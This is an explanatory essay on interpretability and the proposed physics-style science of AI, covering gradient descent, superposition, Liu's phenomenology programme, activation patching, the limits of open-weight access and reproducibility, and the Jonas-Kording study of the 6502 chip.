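# Can interpretability of neural networks support a physics-style science of AI?

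## What would a physics-style science of AI be?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, image generators and most other AI now in use. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network but not the rules the trained network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

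Some researchers, many with a background in physics, propose to close the gap by studying a network as a physicist studies a gas or a magnet. They would measure it, record its regularities, look for simple laws, and then explain those laws from the behaviour of small parts. This approach is usually called "physics of AI". Much of its appeal is that a researcher can read and change every number in a network, which no physicist can do with nature. This access, combined with a physicist's habits, may or may not produce explanations. Physics had its successes with planets, atoms and fluids, which, unlike language models, were not trained to write English.

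### A network in numbers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that replaces any negative sum with zero.

Two neurons in a row are enough to show how training works. The first multiplies the input x by a weight w₁, replaces a negative result with zero, and outputs the result as h. The second multiplies h by a weight w₂ and outputs the answer y. If w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and x = 2, then h = 1 and y = 1. The loss measures how wrong the network is. If the correct answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error, then the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4.

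Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight the computer works out a slope, meaning how fast the loss would change if that weight grew a little. Here the slope is 2(y − 3)h = −4 for w₂ and 2(y − 3)w₂x = −8 for w₁. Both are negative, so increasing either weight reduces the loss. Each weight now moves against its slope, by the slope times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₂ goes from 1 to 1.2 and w₁ from 0.5 to 0.9. The same input then gives h = 1.8, y = 2.16 and a loss of about 0.71. One more step brings the output to 2.98 and the loss below 0.001. For a network of any size, Carleo, Cirac and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning and the physical sciences*, write the rule as

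w(t+1) = w(t) − γ∇R

where R is the average loss over the training examples, ∇R the list of slopes and γ the learning rate. In practice each step uses only a few of the examples, and physicists like to compare the resulting jitter with the thermal noise that shakes a particle.

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are weights. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The number h is an activation, which the network computes for each input, so changing the trained network's input to x = 4 doubles h. Even in a network this small, the weights that training reaches depend on their starting values, because any two positive weights whose product is 1.5 solve the task perfectly.

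Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from the vectors of earlier tokens to the current one, and a block of ordinary neurons then works on each token's vector separately. Each head has its own learned pattern of which tokens matter to which. The heads and the neurons add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the machine-learning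 researcher Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained models that are small by current standards, with eight billion weights, 32 layers and a running vector of 4,096 numbers per token.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The 4,096 numbers are easy to read but hard to interpret, and the field's vocabulary developed around that difficulty. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. If a model has a feature for French text, its activation vector has a larger component along a particular direction when the text is French. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The textbook example involves the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a text, the model can then predict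 "Lovelace" after the next "Ada".

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by finding the features and circuits that produce it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) ties each explanation to one behaviour and one range of examples, and describes the work as a kind of empirical mathematics. The researcher proposes internal variables, derives predictions from them, and tests the predictions by intervening on the model. For example, the researcher can set an activation to zero, or replace it with its value on a different input, and see whether the output changes as predicted.

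Neural networks mostly do not have one feature per neuron. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, three features can be represented as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane. When only feature A is active, with strength 1, a reading along A's arrow gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, which a neuron that discards negative values turns into zero. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without error if only one is active at a time. When A and B are both active with strength 1, though, each reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning they are seldom active at the same time. It is easy to produce in small artificial networks, but for large language models it remains a hypothesis, and both Barez and colleagues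 and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey, describe it as one.

### Tycho before Newton

Ziming Liu, a machine-learning researcher who trained as a physicist, uses an episode from astronomy to illustrate what a science of AI could borrow from physics. In the late sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night, with better instruments than anyone before him. Johannes Kepler compressed those records into three laws, one of which states that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Isaac Newton then derived Kepler's laws from gravity and the laws of motion. Newton's theory also applied to more than the planets Tycho had observed. Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758, after Halley's death.

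Liu (2025) argues in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* that AI research is still at Tycho's stage of collecting observations, and does even that badly, since most people record only a handful of performance scores. Liu considers talk of AI's "Newtonian mechanics" premature and says the field first needs phenomenology, the systematic recording of regularities before there is a theory to explain them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see the field as further along. They argue that a theory of the training process, which they name learning mechanics, is already emerging, and they compare several regularities of training to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because a field can have a few Keplerian formulas for the loss and still lack anything like Tycho's tables for what happens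 inside the network.

Liu blames the shortage on goals and on publication culture. Physicists value understanding for its own sake, even when it isn't yet useful. AI researchers want systems that work, and since larger models kept working better, they could skip the understanding. Liu regards this as a "cognitive debt" that someone will have to repay. Liu also says that a machine-learning conference paper needs either a performance gain or a good story, which can be universality (the same phenomenon appears across many settings) or surprise. Liu's example of a surprise is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, abruptly, starts to get new examples right. Observations that offer neither kind of story get discarded, including many of Liu's own. This is one researcher's testimony, not a survey of what journals reject, but it would explain why the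 list of commonly cited phenomena is so short.

Liu's modest remedy is for researchers to publish small observations even without a complete explanation. The observations should come from toy models that anyone can rerun in a single notebook on an ordinary processor, and researchers should describe each observation from as many angles as possible. One person can report a phenomenon, another can connect it with something seen elsewhere, and a third can find the theory. Liu also argues for more patience with toy models, which researchers tend to drop as soon as they get the result they hoped for, even though there is plenty left to learn from them.

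In a sequel, *Physics of AI – How to Begin*, Liu (2026) reduces the programme to a working question: which models, on which data, show which phenomena? "Model" includes the training procedure as well as the architecture. The data may be real or synthetic, and researchers know exactly how it arose only when it is synthetic. Liu separates phenomena that usually depend on the data, such as the appearance of an induction head, from those that often do not, such as the spectrum of a weight matrix (numbers that summarise how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions).

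The hard part is choosing what to measure. Researchers need some idea of a phenomenon to choose observables, which are quantities defined precisely enough to be measured in a network, but they also need observables to notice the phenomenon. Liu's solution is to start anywhere and iterate. Someone interested in how a network forms features might begin by counting the neurons that respond non-linearly, which is a crude but definite measure. When something odd turns up, they first check whether it persists when the random seed, model and data change. Only then do they form a hypothesis, which suggests the next measurement. In *When should I use physics of AI?* (2026), Liu places this kind of controlled experiment third on a five-step ladder: tuning blindly, logging extra statistics, running controlled experiments, working backwards from a goal to the best settings, and designing new kinds of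 model. Liu also warns students there against turning the method into a doctrine, and recommends it for problems where it works.

### Physicists and neural networks since 1982

The traffic between the two fields is older than the slogan. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield built a network with a memory by borrowing the theory of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which some pairs of atoms favour pointing the same way and others favour pointing opposite ways. Let each node i have a value sᵢ of +1 or −1, like a black or white pixel, and let wᵢⱼ be the strength of the connection between nodes i and j. The network then has an energy,

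E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

which is low when strongly connected nodes agree. To store an image, one sets the connections so that the image has low energy. To recall it from a damaged copy, the network goes through the nodes one at a time and flips any whose flip lowers the energy. In Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025), Elise Cutts compares recall to rolling downhill. Geoffrey Hinton later turned Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine, which can learn the typical traits of its examples and generate new ones.

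Physicists could now ask questions about networks that they already knew how to answer for magnets. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated how many memories a Hopfield network can hold before recall breaks down, and linked that limit to a transition in the spin glass. In 1987 and 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked what fraction of all possible weight settings gets a given set of examples right. The network reaches capacity when that fraction shrinks to zero. The mathematics treats the training data as the frozen disorder in a material, and according to the textbook chapter *Neural networks* (2023), it gave results on capacity and generalisation that rigorous methods of the time could not reach. According to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), Géza Györgyi showed in 1990 that a single-layer network can jump sharply from bad to good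 performance on new examples.

These were real derivations, but machine-learning practitioners largely ignored them. Carleo and colleagues write that the field peaked in the early 1990s and that its influence on practice was "rather minor". The physicists computed typical behaviour for very simple networks on random data, whereas learning theorists wanted guarantees that hold for any data. A 2016 experiment later exposed a problem with those guarantees. It found that standard image networks can memorise completely random labels, which means the usual bounds on their error are uninformative, yet the same networks do well on new images when the labels are true. In 2019, Carleo and colleagues compared the situation with physics just before quantum mechanics, when existing theory could not explain many experiments. By then, physicists had returned to the field. In October 2024, Hopfield and Hinton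 won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) that their work used tools from physics to lay the foundation of today's machine learning.

The prize honoured physics as a source of methods for building networks. Using the physicist's way of working to study existing networks is a different project, and Sébastien Bubeck's programme at Microsoft Research is an early example. The abstract of a 2023 Microsoft Research talk, *Physics of AI*, describes two steps, controlled experiments and then toy mathematical models with reasoning that need not be fully rigorous. For the experiments, it cites LEGO, a task introduced in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022) by Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, including Bubeck. They gave transformers shuffled chains of assignments such as a = +1; b = −a; e = +b, and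 trained them to state the value of every variable. In the most informative runs, the chains had twelve variables and the models received correct answers for only the first six during training. BERT, a standard transformer, did somewhat better than chance on the seventh variable but not on later ones. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and had some success on the ninth.

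Zhang and colleagues suspected that ALBERT had learned a loop that resolves one more link at each layer. They tested this by training a simple classifier on every layer's activations to find the depth at which each variable's value became readable. In ALBERT, that depth increased almost linearly with the variable's position in the chain, and the relationship was less linear in BERT. This is a specific difference between two architectures on particular data, the kind of result Liu's working question calls for, found three years before Liu posed it.

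Allen-Zhu's programme applies the same recipe to language models on a much larger scale. The 2024 tutorial *Physics of Language Models* splits intelligence into parts such as language structure, knowledge and reasoning, builds artificial training data for each, and looks for laws that hold for language models in general. It also probes the models' internals. The latest instalment tests conclusions from models with under 100 million weights on 64 new models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights each. The larger models were trained on web text filtered for quality and partly rewritten by language models. Allen-Zhu reports that predictions based on the small models about which architectures do better largely held.

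In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the Stanford physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli (2026) calls for the broadest version of this ambition, a single science of intelligence that covers brains and machines and draws on physics, neuroscience and AI. Neuroscience belongs in it because brains show how much more efficient AI could become. A language model trains on some ten trillion words, compared with the hundred million or so that a person encounters. Training a large model can also take tens of megawatts, whereas a brain runs on 20 watts. Physics belongs in it because, since Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", physicists have specialised in properties that appear only when many simple parts interact.

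Ganguli's best example is the puzzle of why gradient descent so seldom gets stuck in a poor solution, as a ball rolling down a rugged hillside gets stuck in a high valley. In a landscape with a billion dimensions, a resting place must curve upwards in all billion directions. If each direction went up or down like the toss of a coin, this would be extremely unlikely. Real landscapes are not that random, but the theory of spin glasses supports the intuition. In that theory, nearly every flat spot away from the bottom is a saddle, with some way down, and true minima cluster near the lowest loss. Ganguli says only that this "may" explain why training succeeds, which is appropriately cautious for an argument by analogy.

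### Four tests

The researchers discussed here all want to understand AI, but they mean different things by understanding. Ganguli borrows Richard Feynman's standard, that we understand a physical system if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. By that standard, running a network and watching what it does isn't enough to understand it. Liu (2023) sets a more practical standard in *A Good ML Theory is Like Physics*, that a theory should compress past observations and predict new ones, and quotes a 1964 paper in *Science*: "A theory which cannot be mortally endangered cannot be alive." Simon and colleagues want their theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Four tests for an individual result follow from these standards.

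| Test | What a result needs in order to pass | Where the proponents ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | A definition so precise that two laboratories would get the same number from the same network | Liu on observables; "mathematical" in Simon and colleagues |
| A simple law | A short formula that replaces a long record of measurements | Liu on compression; "intuitive" in Simon and colleagues |
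| A derivation from lower-level facts | An argument that leads from architecture, data and training rule to the law, with its assumptions in view | "Fundamental" in Simon and colleagues; Ganguli on Feynman |
| A successful advance prediction | A claim on record before an experiment that could have refuted it | Liu on endangered theories; "predictive" in Simon and colleagues |

The table leaves out three of the seven virtues. Comprehensiveness is missing because only a whole theory can have it. Including usefulness would prejudge the matter, since Liu asks for patience with knowledge that has no use yet. Humility, by which Simon and colleagues mean stating where a theory stops working, applies to every row, because a law found in small networks can't be assumed to hold in larger ones until someone checks. A result can be worth having without passing all four tests, as Kepler's law of planetary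 periods was for the nearly seventy years before it was derived.

Liu's own work on grokking shows the tests in use. The puzzle was the long delay between memorising and generalising, and Liu looked for one quantity that might govern it. The choice fell on the weight norm, the overall size of all the weights taken together. In a typical run the norm rose while the network memorised, within the first hundred steps or so, and fell while it generalised, after five to ten thousand. Once the network has memorised everything, the training loss is close to zero and hardly pushes the weights any more. What remains is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction γ at each step (here γ is the strength of the decay, no longer the learning rate). Suppose solutions that generalise have a smaller norm than solutions that memorise. The network must then drift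 from a norm N₀ down to some N₁, and at a shrinkage rate of γ the trip takes a time of

t = ln(N₀/N₁)/γ

Halving the weight decay should double the delay. Liu thought this relation sounded too good to be true, but experiments confirmed it. Starting with smaller weights and holding their norm constant eliminated the delay, as the same picture implies.

The weight norm is measurable, the law is very simple, and its prediction could have proved wrong. But the derivation is only partial. The law follows from the training rule if generalising solutions have a smaller norm, but that premise is a mental picture supported by some measurements, and Liu calls the account "a bit oversimplified". The formula also gives the time at which the network starts to generalise but does not describe what the network computes from then on, which is what mechanistic interpretability tries to find.

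## What can be observed in a network that cannot be observed in nature?

In the January 2026 blog post *What's the difference*, Liu argues that AI is easier to study than physics because researchers have complete access to a network's numbers.

By Liu's rough count, physics has taken 400 years to reach its present state. Part of the delay was practical, because physicists started with objects people can see and touch and had to wait for better microscopes and telescopes at each stage as they worked down to atoms and quarks and up to stars and galaxies. The rest was philosophical, because physicists can't look up the laws of nature and have to infer them from what they observe. They don't know whether electrons and quarks have smaller parts or what lies beyond the observable universe, and they often can't show how the behaviour of large things arises from that of small ones.

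Liu thinks AI researchers avoid the limits physicists face in observing nature. They know a network's smallest parts, its weights and neurons, because people designed them. They know where the network ends, and they know the rule by which it changes, gradient descent, because people wrote it into the code. They can study one weight or the whole network at any moment, without working through the scales in between. The only practical limit Liu mentions is computing power. Liu concludes that the physics of AI is "technically a simpler game than physics", and that small-scale mechanisms must in principle be able to explain whatever a network does at large scale. Simon and colleagues agree that "nothing about the learning process is hidden" and attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity.

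Mathematics resembles a network in having known smallest parts, its axioms, but Liu considers it harder than the study of networks. Mathematicians mostly build upwards from the axioms, whereas an AI researcher can start at any level. Levels and intermediate steps are hard to define in mathematics because the space of possible statements is infinite, while everything in a network lies between one neuron and the whole. Mathematicians also insist on a rigour that AI researchers do not, with physicists somewhere in the middle. The argument about levels is weaker than it seems, because interpretability researchers mostly want to find groups of parts, such as circuits, and even a finite network contains an astronomical number of possible groups.

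### Networks, laboratories and the cosmos

Liu's contrast is strongest against cosmology, where physicists have the least freedom to repeat experiments or intervene. They can do both in a laboratory, so a fair comparison needs to include laboratory physics too.

| | Laboratory physics | Cosmology | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The instrument sets the limit | The telescope sets the limit, and signals fade with distance | Every number, to its last stored digit |
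| Noise | Instrument error and thermal jitter | The same, plus whatever lies in the line of sight | None in the reading; random choices and rounding in the training |
| Disturbance by measurement | Often negligible, but unavoidable in quantum systems | None | None, since reading only copies a number |
| Horizon | Seldom a problem | Light from beyond it has not reached us | None inside the network; moments of training that nobody saved are lost |
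| Repeatability | New samples under similar conditions | One universe, no second run | Exact copies, and nearly exact reruns |
| Intervention | Whatever the apparatus can heat, push or irradiate | None | Any weight or activation, alone or in combination |

Disturbance is where the difference runs deepest. A thermometer takes a little heat from whatever it measures, and a careful experimenter can make that loss as small as necessary. Quantum mechanics sets a floor. The more sharply a particle's position is defined, the less sharply its momentum can be, and the product of the two uncertainties never falls below a fixed value:

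Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

where ħ is a constant of nature. No better instrument gets round this. By contrast, copying an activation to disk leaves the original in place, and the researcher can read every other activation in the same run. The software that does the recording may occasionally change how the computer groups its arithmetic, and so alter a last digit. The researcher can check for that by comparing the outputs with and without it.

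Repeatability helps researchers tell laws from accidents. In *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, the cosmologist George Ellis points out that nobody can experiment on the universe or compare it with another, and he doubts whether it makes sense to speak of a law that applies to a single object. *Cosmology and Science Education* (2012) adds that without reruns under altered conditions, it may be impossible to tell which properties of the universe follow from laws and which are accidents. An AI researcher can train the same network from ten random seeds. Any property that recurs in all ten is a candidate for a law, and one that appears in only one is probably an accident of the seed. Cosmologists rely on simulations instead, as *A democratic Cosmos?* (2019) notes, and must then argue that the simulation resembles the sky, which is an argument that researchers working with copies of a network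 don't need to make.

### Activation patching

Because researchers can intervene freely in a network, they can run a kind of experiment that physics rarely allows. In activation patching, a researcher takes activations from one run of a model and inserts them into another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, replacing one activation, such as the output of the neurons in layer 10, with the saved value and leaving the rest of the computation to proceed as usual. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. The researcher then repeats the test for the other layers.

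The choice of sentences determines what the experiment isolates. The two prompts share the same language and grammar and require the same kind of fact, so the patch changes only the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model represents the language. Setting the activation to zero is a much less specific test, because it removes all the information the activation carries.

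A meteorologist could do the same to a storm only in a simulation. In the real atmosphere, they would have to stop the storm halfway, change the air pressure over one town to what it would have been if the storm had started elsewhere, keep every other molecule as it was, and then let the storm resume.

Experimenters who use patching can still miss parts of a circuit if they patch in only one direction. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, from a corrupted one, on which it doesn't. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose component C works only if A and B are both correct. Then restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone breaks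 it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A has no effect because B still works.

Language models contain such redundancy. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads that normally do little take over. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup heads made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect. The remaining 30 per cent is usually still enough to identify the original head. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts that the researcher tried, and it doesn't establish that the components found are the smallest sufficient set.

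Computation is another constraint. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a single test as taking three runs of the model, one for each of the two prompts and one with the patch. A full sweep needs a separate patched run for every component. The open language model in *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) has 70 billion weights and 80 layers of 64 attention heads, so patching each head once would take 5,120 runs for a single pair of prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual shortcut of estimating every patch's effect from the model's gradients, then running the real test only on the most promising candidates.

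### Brains offer less access

Researchers can record far more of an artificial network than neuroscientists can record of a brain. Ganguli says the human brain has a hundred billion neurons, and that researchers working with animals can record thousands. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah writes that neuroscientists have limited control over which neurons they record and can present only so many stimuli. It isn't unusual to record how every neuron in an artificial network responds to millions of images or texts. The 70-billion-weight Apertus model has about 3.4 million neurons, and a researcher can read them all for every token.

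Some neuroscientists get closer to such access by training a network to imitate part of the brain and then experimenting on the network. Ganguli describes a "digital twin" of the retina that predicted how a real retina responds to films of natural scenes and reproduced the results of two decades of experiments. Researchers can also intervene to some extent in living brains. In mice, stimulating twenty well-chosen neurons was enough to trigger a perception.

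Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) agree in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that biology offers nothing like the access and control researchers have with neural networks. But they also point out that single neurons, in both brains and networks, often respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads do too, so a network's visible components are not its natural units. AI researchers can record a network completely, so they don't have the neuroscientist's shortage of data, but they still have to work out which units to describe.

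### The cost of recording everything

Apertus is a convenient model for working out what "every weight and every activation" would amount to. Its residual stream is 8,192 numbers wide, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same depth and width for Meta's model of that size, so the figures are not peculiar to one project. At two bytes per number:

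- One snapshot of the weights: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes
- The residual stream for one token: 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes
- The residual stream for every training token: 1.3 megabytes × 15 trillion ≈ 20 exabytes

The supercomputer that trained Apertus has a 100-petabyte main disk system, and storing 20 exabytes would take about 200 of them. The individual neurons would take up another 100 exabytes, since each layer has 43,008 of them.

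The weights are far easier to store. If every training step used 16.8 million tokens, the batch size that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report for their full-scale tests, the run would take about 890,000 steps. Saving the weights at every step would take 125 petabytes. Resuming training from a snapshot also requires the running averages that the training procedure keeps for each weight, which bring the snapshot to about 840 gigabytes for a model of this size, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In practice, the Apertus team saved the training state every 250 steps to recover from crashes.

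A researcher who has a finished model's weights and a text can recompute any activation when it is needed, so there is no need to store all 20 exabytes. Activations from the middle of training can be recomputed only if someone saved the weights at that point.

### Who is allowed to look

Liu writes that "we are the creator", but the best-known models were created by the staff of a few companies. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how access varies. Outsiders can exchange text with closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, but they can't see the weights or even the architecture. Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek publish the final weights, which is enough for activation patching, but disclose much less about the training data. The developers of OLMo, Apertus and Pythia also publish the data and the training recipe.

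Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases on 24 criteria about how the developers trained the models. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, while the 14 more fully open ones met 16.07. None of the 27 included the training code or enough information to reconstruct the training data. Documentation has not improved steadily either, and DeepSeek's score, for example, fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. For most open-weight models, then, an outsider can examine the trained network in full detail but not the process that produced it.

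Few developers publish snapshots from the middle of training. The OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families have them, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used these families to study the order in which models acquire skills. Pythia has 154 snapshots for each model size (*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, 2026). Of two newer models, OLMo-3-7B has a snapshot about every 4 billion tokens and the smaller Apertus model has one about every 210 billion (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026). A change that took 10 billion tokens would show up in two or three OLMo snapshots but could fall entirely between two Apertus snapshots.

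### Runs that do not repeat

Anyone with the code, the data and the random seed could in theory fill such gaps by running the training again, but the second run usually drifts away from the first. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which train most networks, split long sums into thousands of pieces, and Donaghy and colleagues explain that different hardware combines the pieces in different orders.

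The discrepancy starts in the last digits and grows during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that two runs with the same configuration end at "meaningfully different models". A physics-style science can tolerate these differences between runs if its observables behave like the pressure of a gas, which is reproducible even though the motions of the individual molecules are not. A claim about one particular neuron is more vulnerable, because that neuron may do something else in the next run.

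A training run can be repeated exactly if some speed is sacrificed. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn fixed the order of every sum, every random draw and every piece of data while training a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 steps on a single ordinary machine, whether it has an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or only a CPU, and get identical bits. Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so the team published a snapshot every 100 steps and asks many independent auditors to check individual steps. Much larger projects have adopted part of the idea. DeepSeek, for example, made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end.

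### Is a network a closed system?

Liu's boldest claim is that small-scale mechanisms in AI systems must always be able to explain large-scale phenomena. Liu argues that this follows because AI systems are closed, in that "we know exactly how they evolve because we train them ourselves".

In one sense, every output of a neural network can be explained completely. To explain why a model with 70 billion weights wrote "Rome", one could list the roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations that produced the word. The list would be complete, but nobody would learn anything from it. Every computer program has an explanation of this kind. Such an explanation fails the standard of understanding that Ganguli borrows from Feynman, because it only retraces the calculation.

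Knowing all of a system's parts and rules doesn't guarantee an explanation shorter than a full list of them. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. The rule takes two sentences to state, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary starting pattern will eventually die out. That result doesn't apply directly to a network, which always finishes computing its next token, but short explanations of networks are also hard to find. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes finding the smallest circuit for a task as intractable, with only approximate methods available. Apertus, for example, has 5,120 attention heads, which can form 2⁵¹²⁰ different groups, a number with more than 1,500 digits.

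Liu concedes most of this. Liu promises an explanation but adds in the same sentence that such explanations are "not always useful". Liu also admits to having "no clue" yet how to connect one level with the next, and hopes that more experiments will help. It is also unclear whether the available evidence would single out one useful explanation.

Being able to observe everything in a network in principle is still useful. When Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, astronomers first looked for an undiscovered planet, but the explanation turned out to be a new theory of gravity. An AI researcher whose explanation fails never has to consider undiscovered forces inside the network, because whatever is missing from the explanation is somewhere in the weights and activations.

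However, the causes of what a network contains lie partly outside it, in training data whose origins are only partly known, as Liu's own *Physics of AI* concedes. If a model has a feature for French, for example, part of the reason is that people write in French on the internet. Simon and colleagues add that although anyone with the dataset can read every training example, the data as a whole have "defied simple characterization".

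A model in use is even more open. What a chatbot writes depends on what its user types, and a model that searches the web or runs programs takes in results that nobody could have worked out from its weights. Its output also affects what it reads next. A developer who logs every input can replay the exchange afterwards, at least approximately, but cannot predict it from the model alone. Other users' requests can also have a small influence, because a server often processes several requests together, and the size of that batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites tests on a model with seven billion weights in which changes to the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

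## Does seeing everything amount to understanding?

Many neuroscientists believe that their main problem is a lack of data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that belief on a computer chip. They chose the MOS 6502 because engineers understand it completely. The Apple I used this processor, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches), and written a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran the simulated chip while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a behaviour and each transistor as a neuron that fires when it switches on.

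Jonas and Kording's access to the chip was about as good as an AI researcher's access to a network. They could record everything, repeat any run exactly and remove any transistor. They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction might tell the arithmetic unit to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead them to anything like this account.

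| Method | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Transistors fall into several types | There is only one physical type |
| Remove transistors one at a time | Some removals stop one game and not the others | No transistor specialises in a game |
| Compare each transistor's firing with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The ones examined have no direct role in setting it |
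| Average the activity over each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers influence the accumulator, where results collect, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not influence the registers | Influence runs both ways |
| Reduce all the activity to six underlying signals | Some signals match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

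The removal experiment is the closest to what interpretability researchers do. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These aren't "Donkey Kong transistors", as a naive experimenter could have concluded, but parts of simple components such as adders, which one game happened to use during start-up and another did not.

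Jonas and Kording concluded that unlimited data is "in no way sufficient" for a real understanding of the brain. They admit that their experiments were partly to blame. A video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and they wrote that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. AI researchers can do the equivalent by comparing two prompts that differ only in the landmark they mention, which isolates one step of a language model's computation. But the chip was easier to study in another respect, because engineers built it in modules and can check any explanation against the design. Gradient descent produces no design to check against, so a researcher who misreads a language model may never find out.

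### Weights that could have been different

Some of what a researcher can read in a network is arbitrary. Take a neuron that multiplies its input x by a weight w and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The next layer multiplies the neuron's output by a second weight, a. Together they compute

a · ReLU(wx)

If w = 2 and a = 3, an input of 5 gives an activation of 10 and a final value of 30. If w = 6 and a = 1, that input gives an activation of 30 but the same final value. In general, multiplying w by any positive number c and dividing a by c leaves the final value unchanged for every input. The final value depends on the product wa, which is 6 in both cases, so we can learn nothing about what the network computes from the input weight and the activation alone.

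If every electric potential in the universe rose by 100 volts, no experiment could detect the change, because only differences in potential drive a current. A bird can sit on a high-voltage line for the same reason. Physicists call this kind of redundancy in a description gauge freedom, and they require that anything they measure not depend on which of the equivalent descriptions they choose. A good observable for neural networks has to meet the same requirement.

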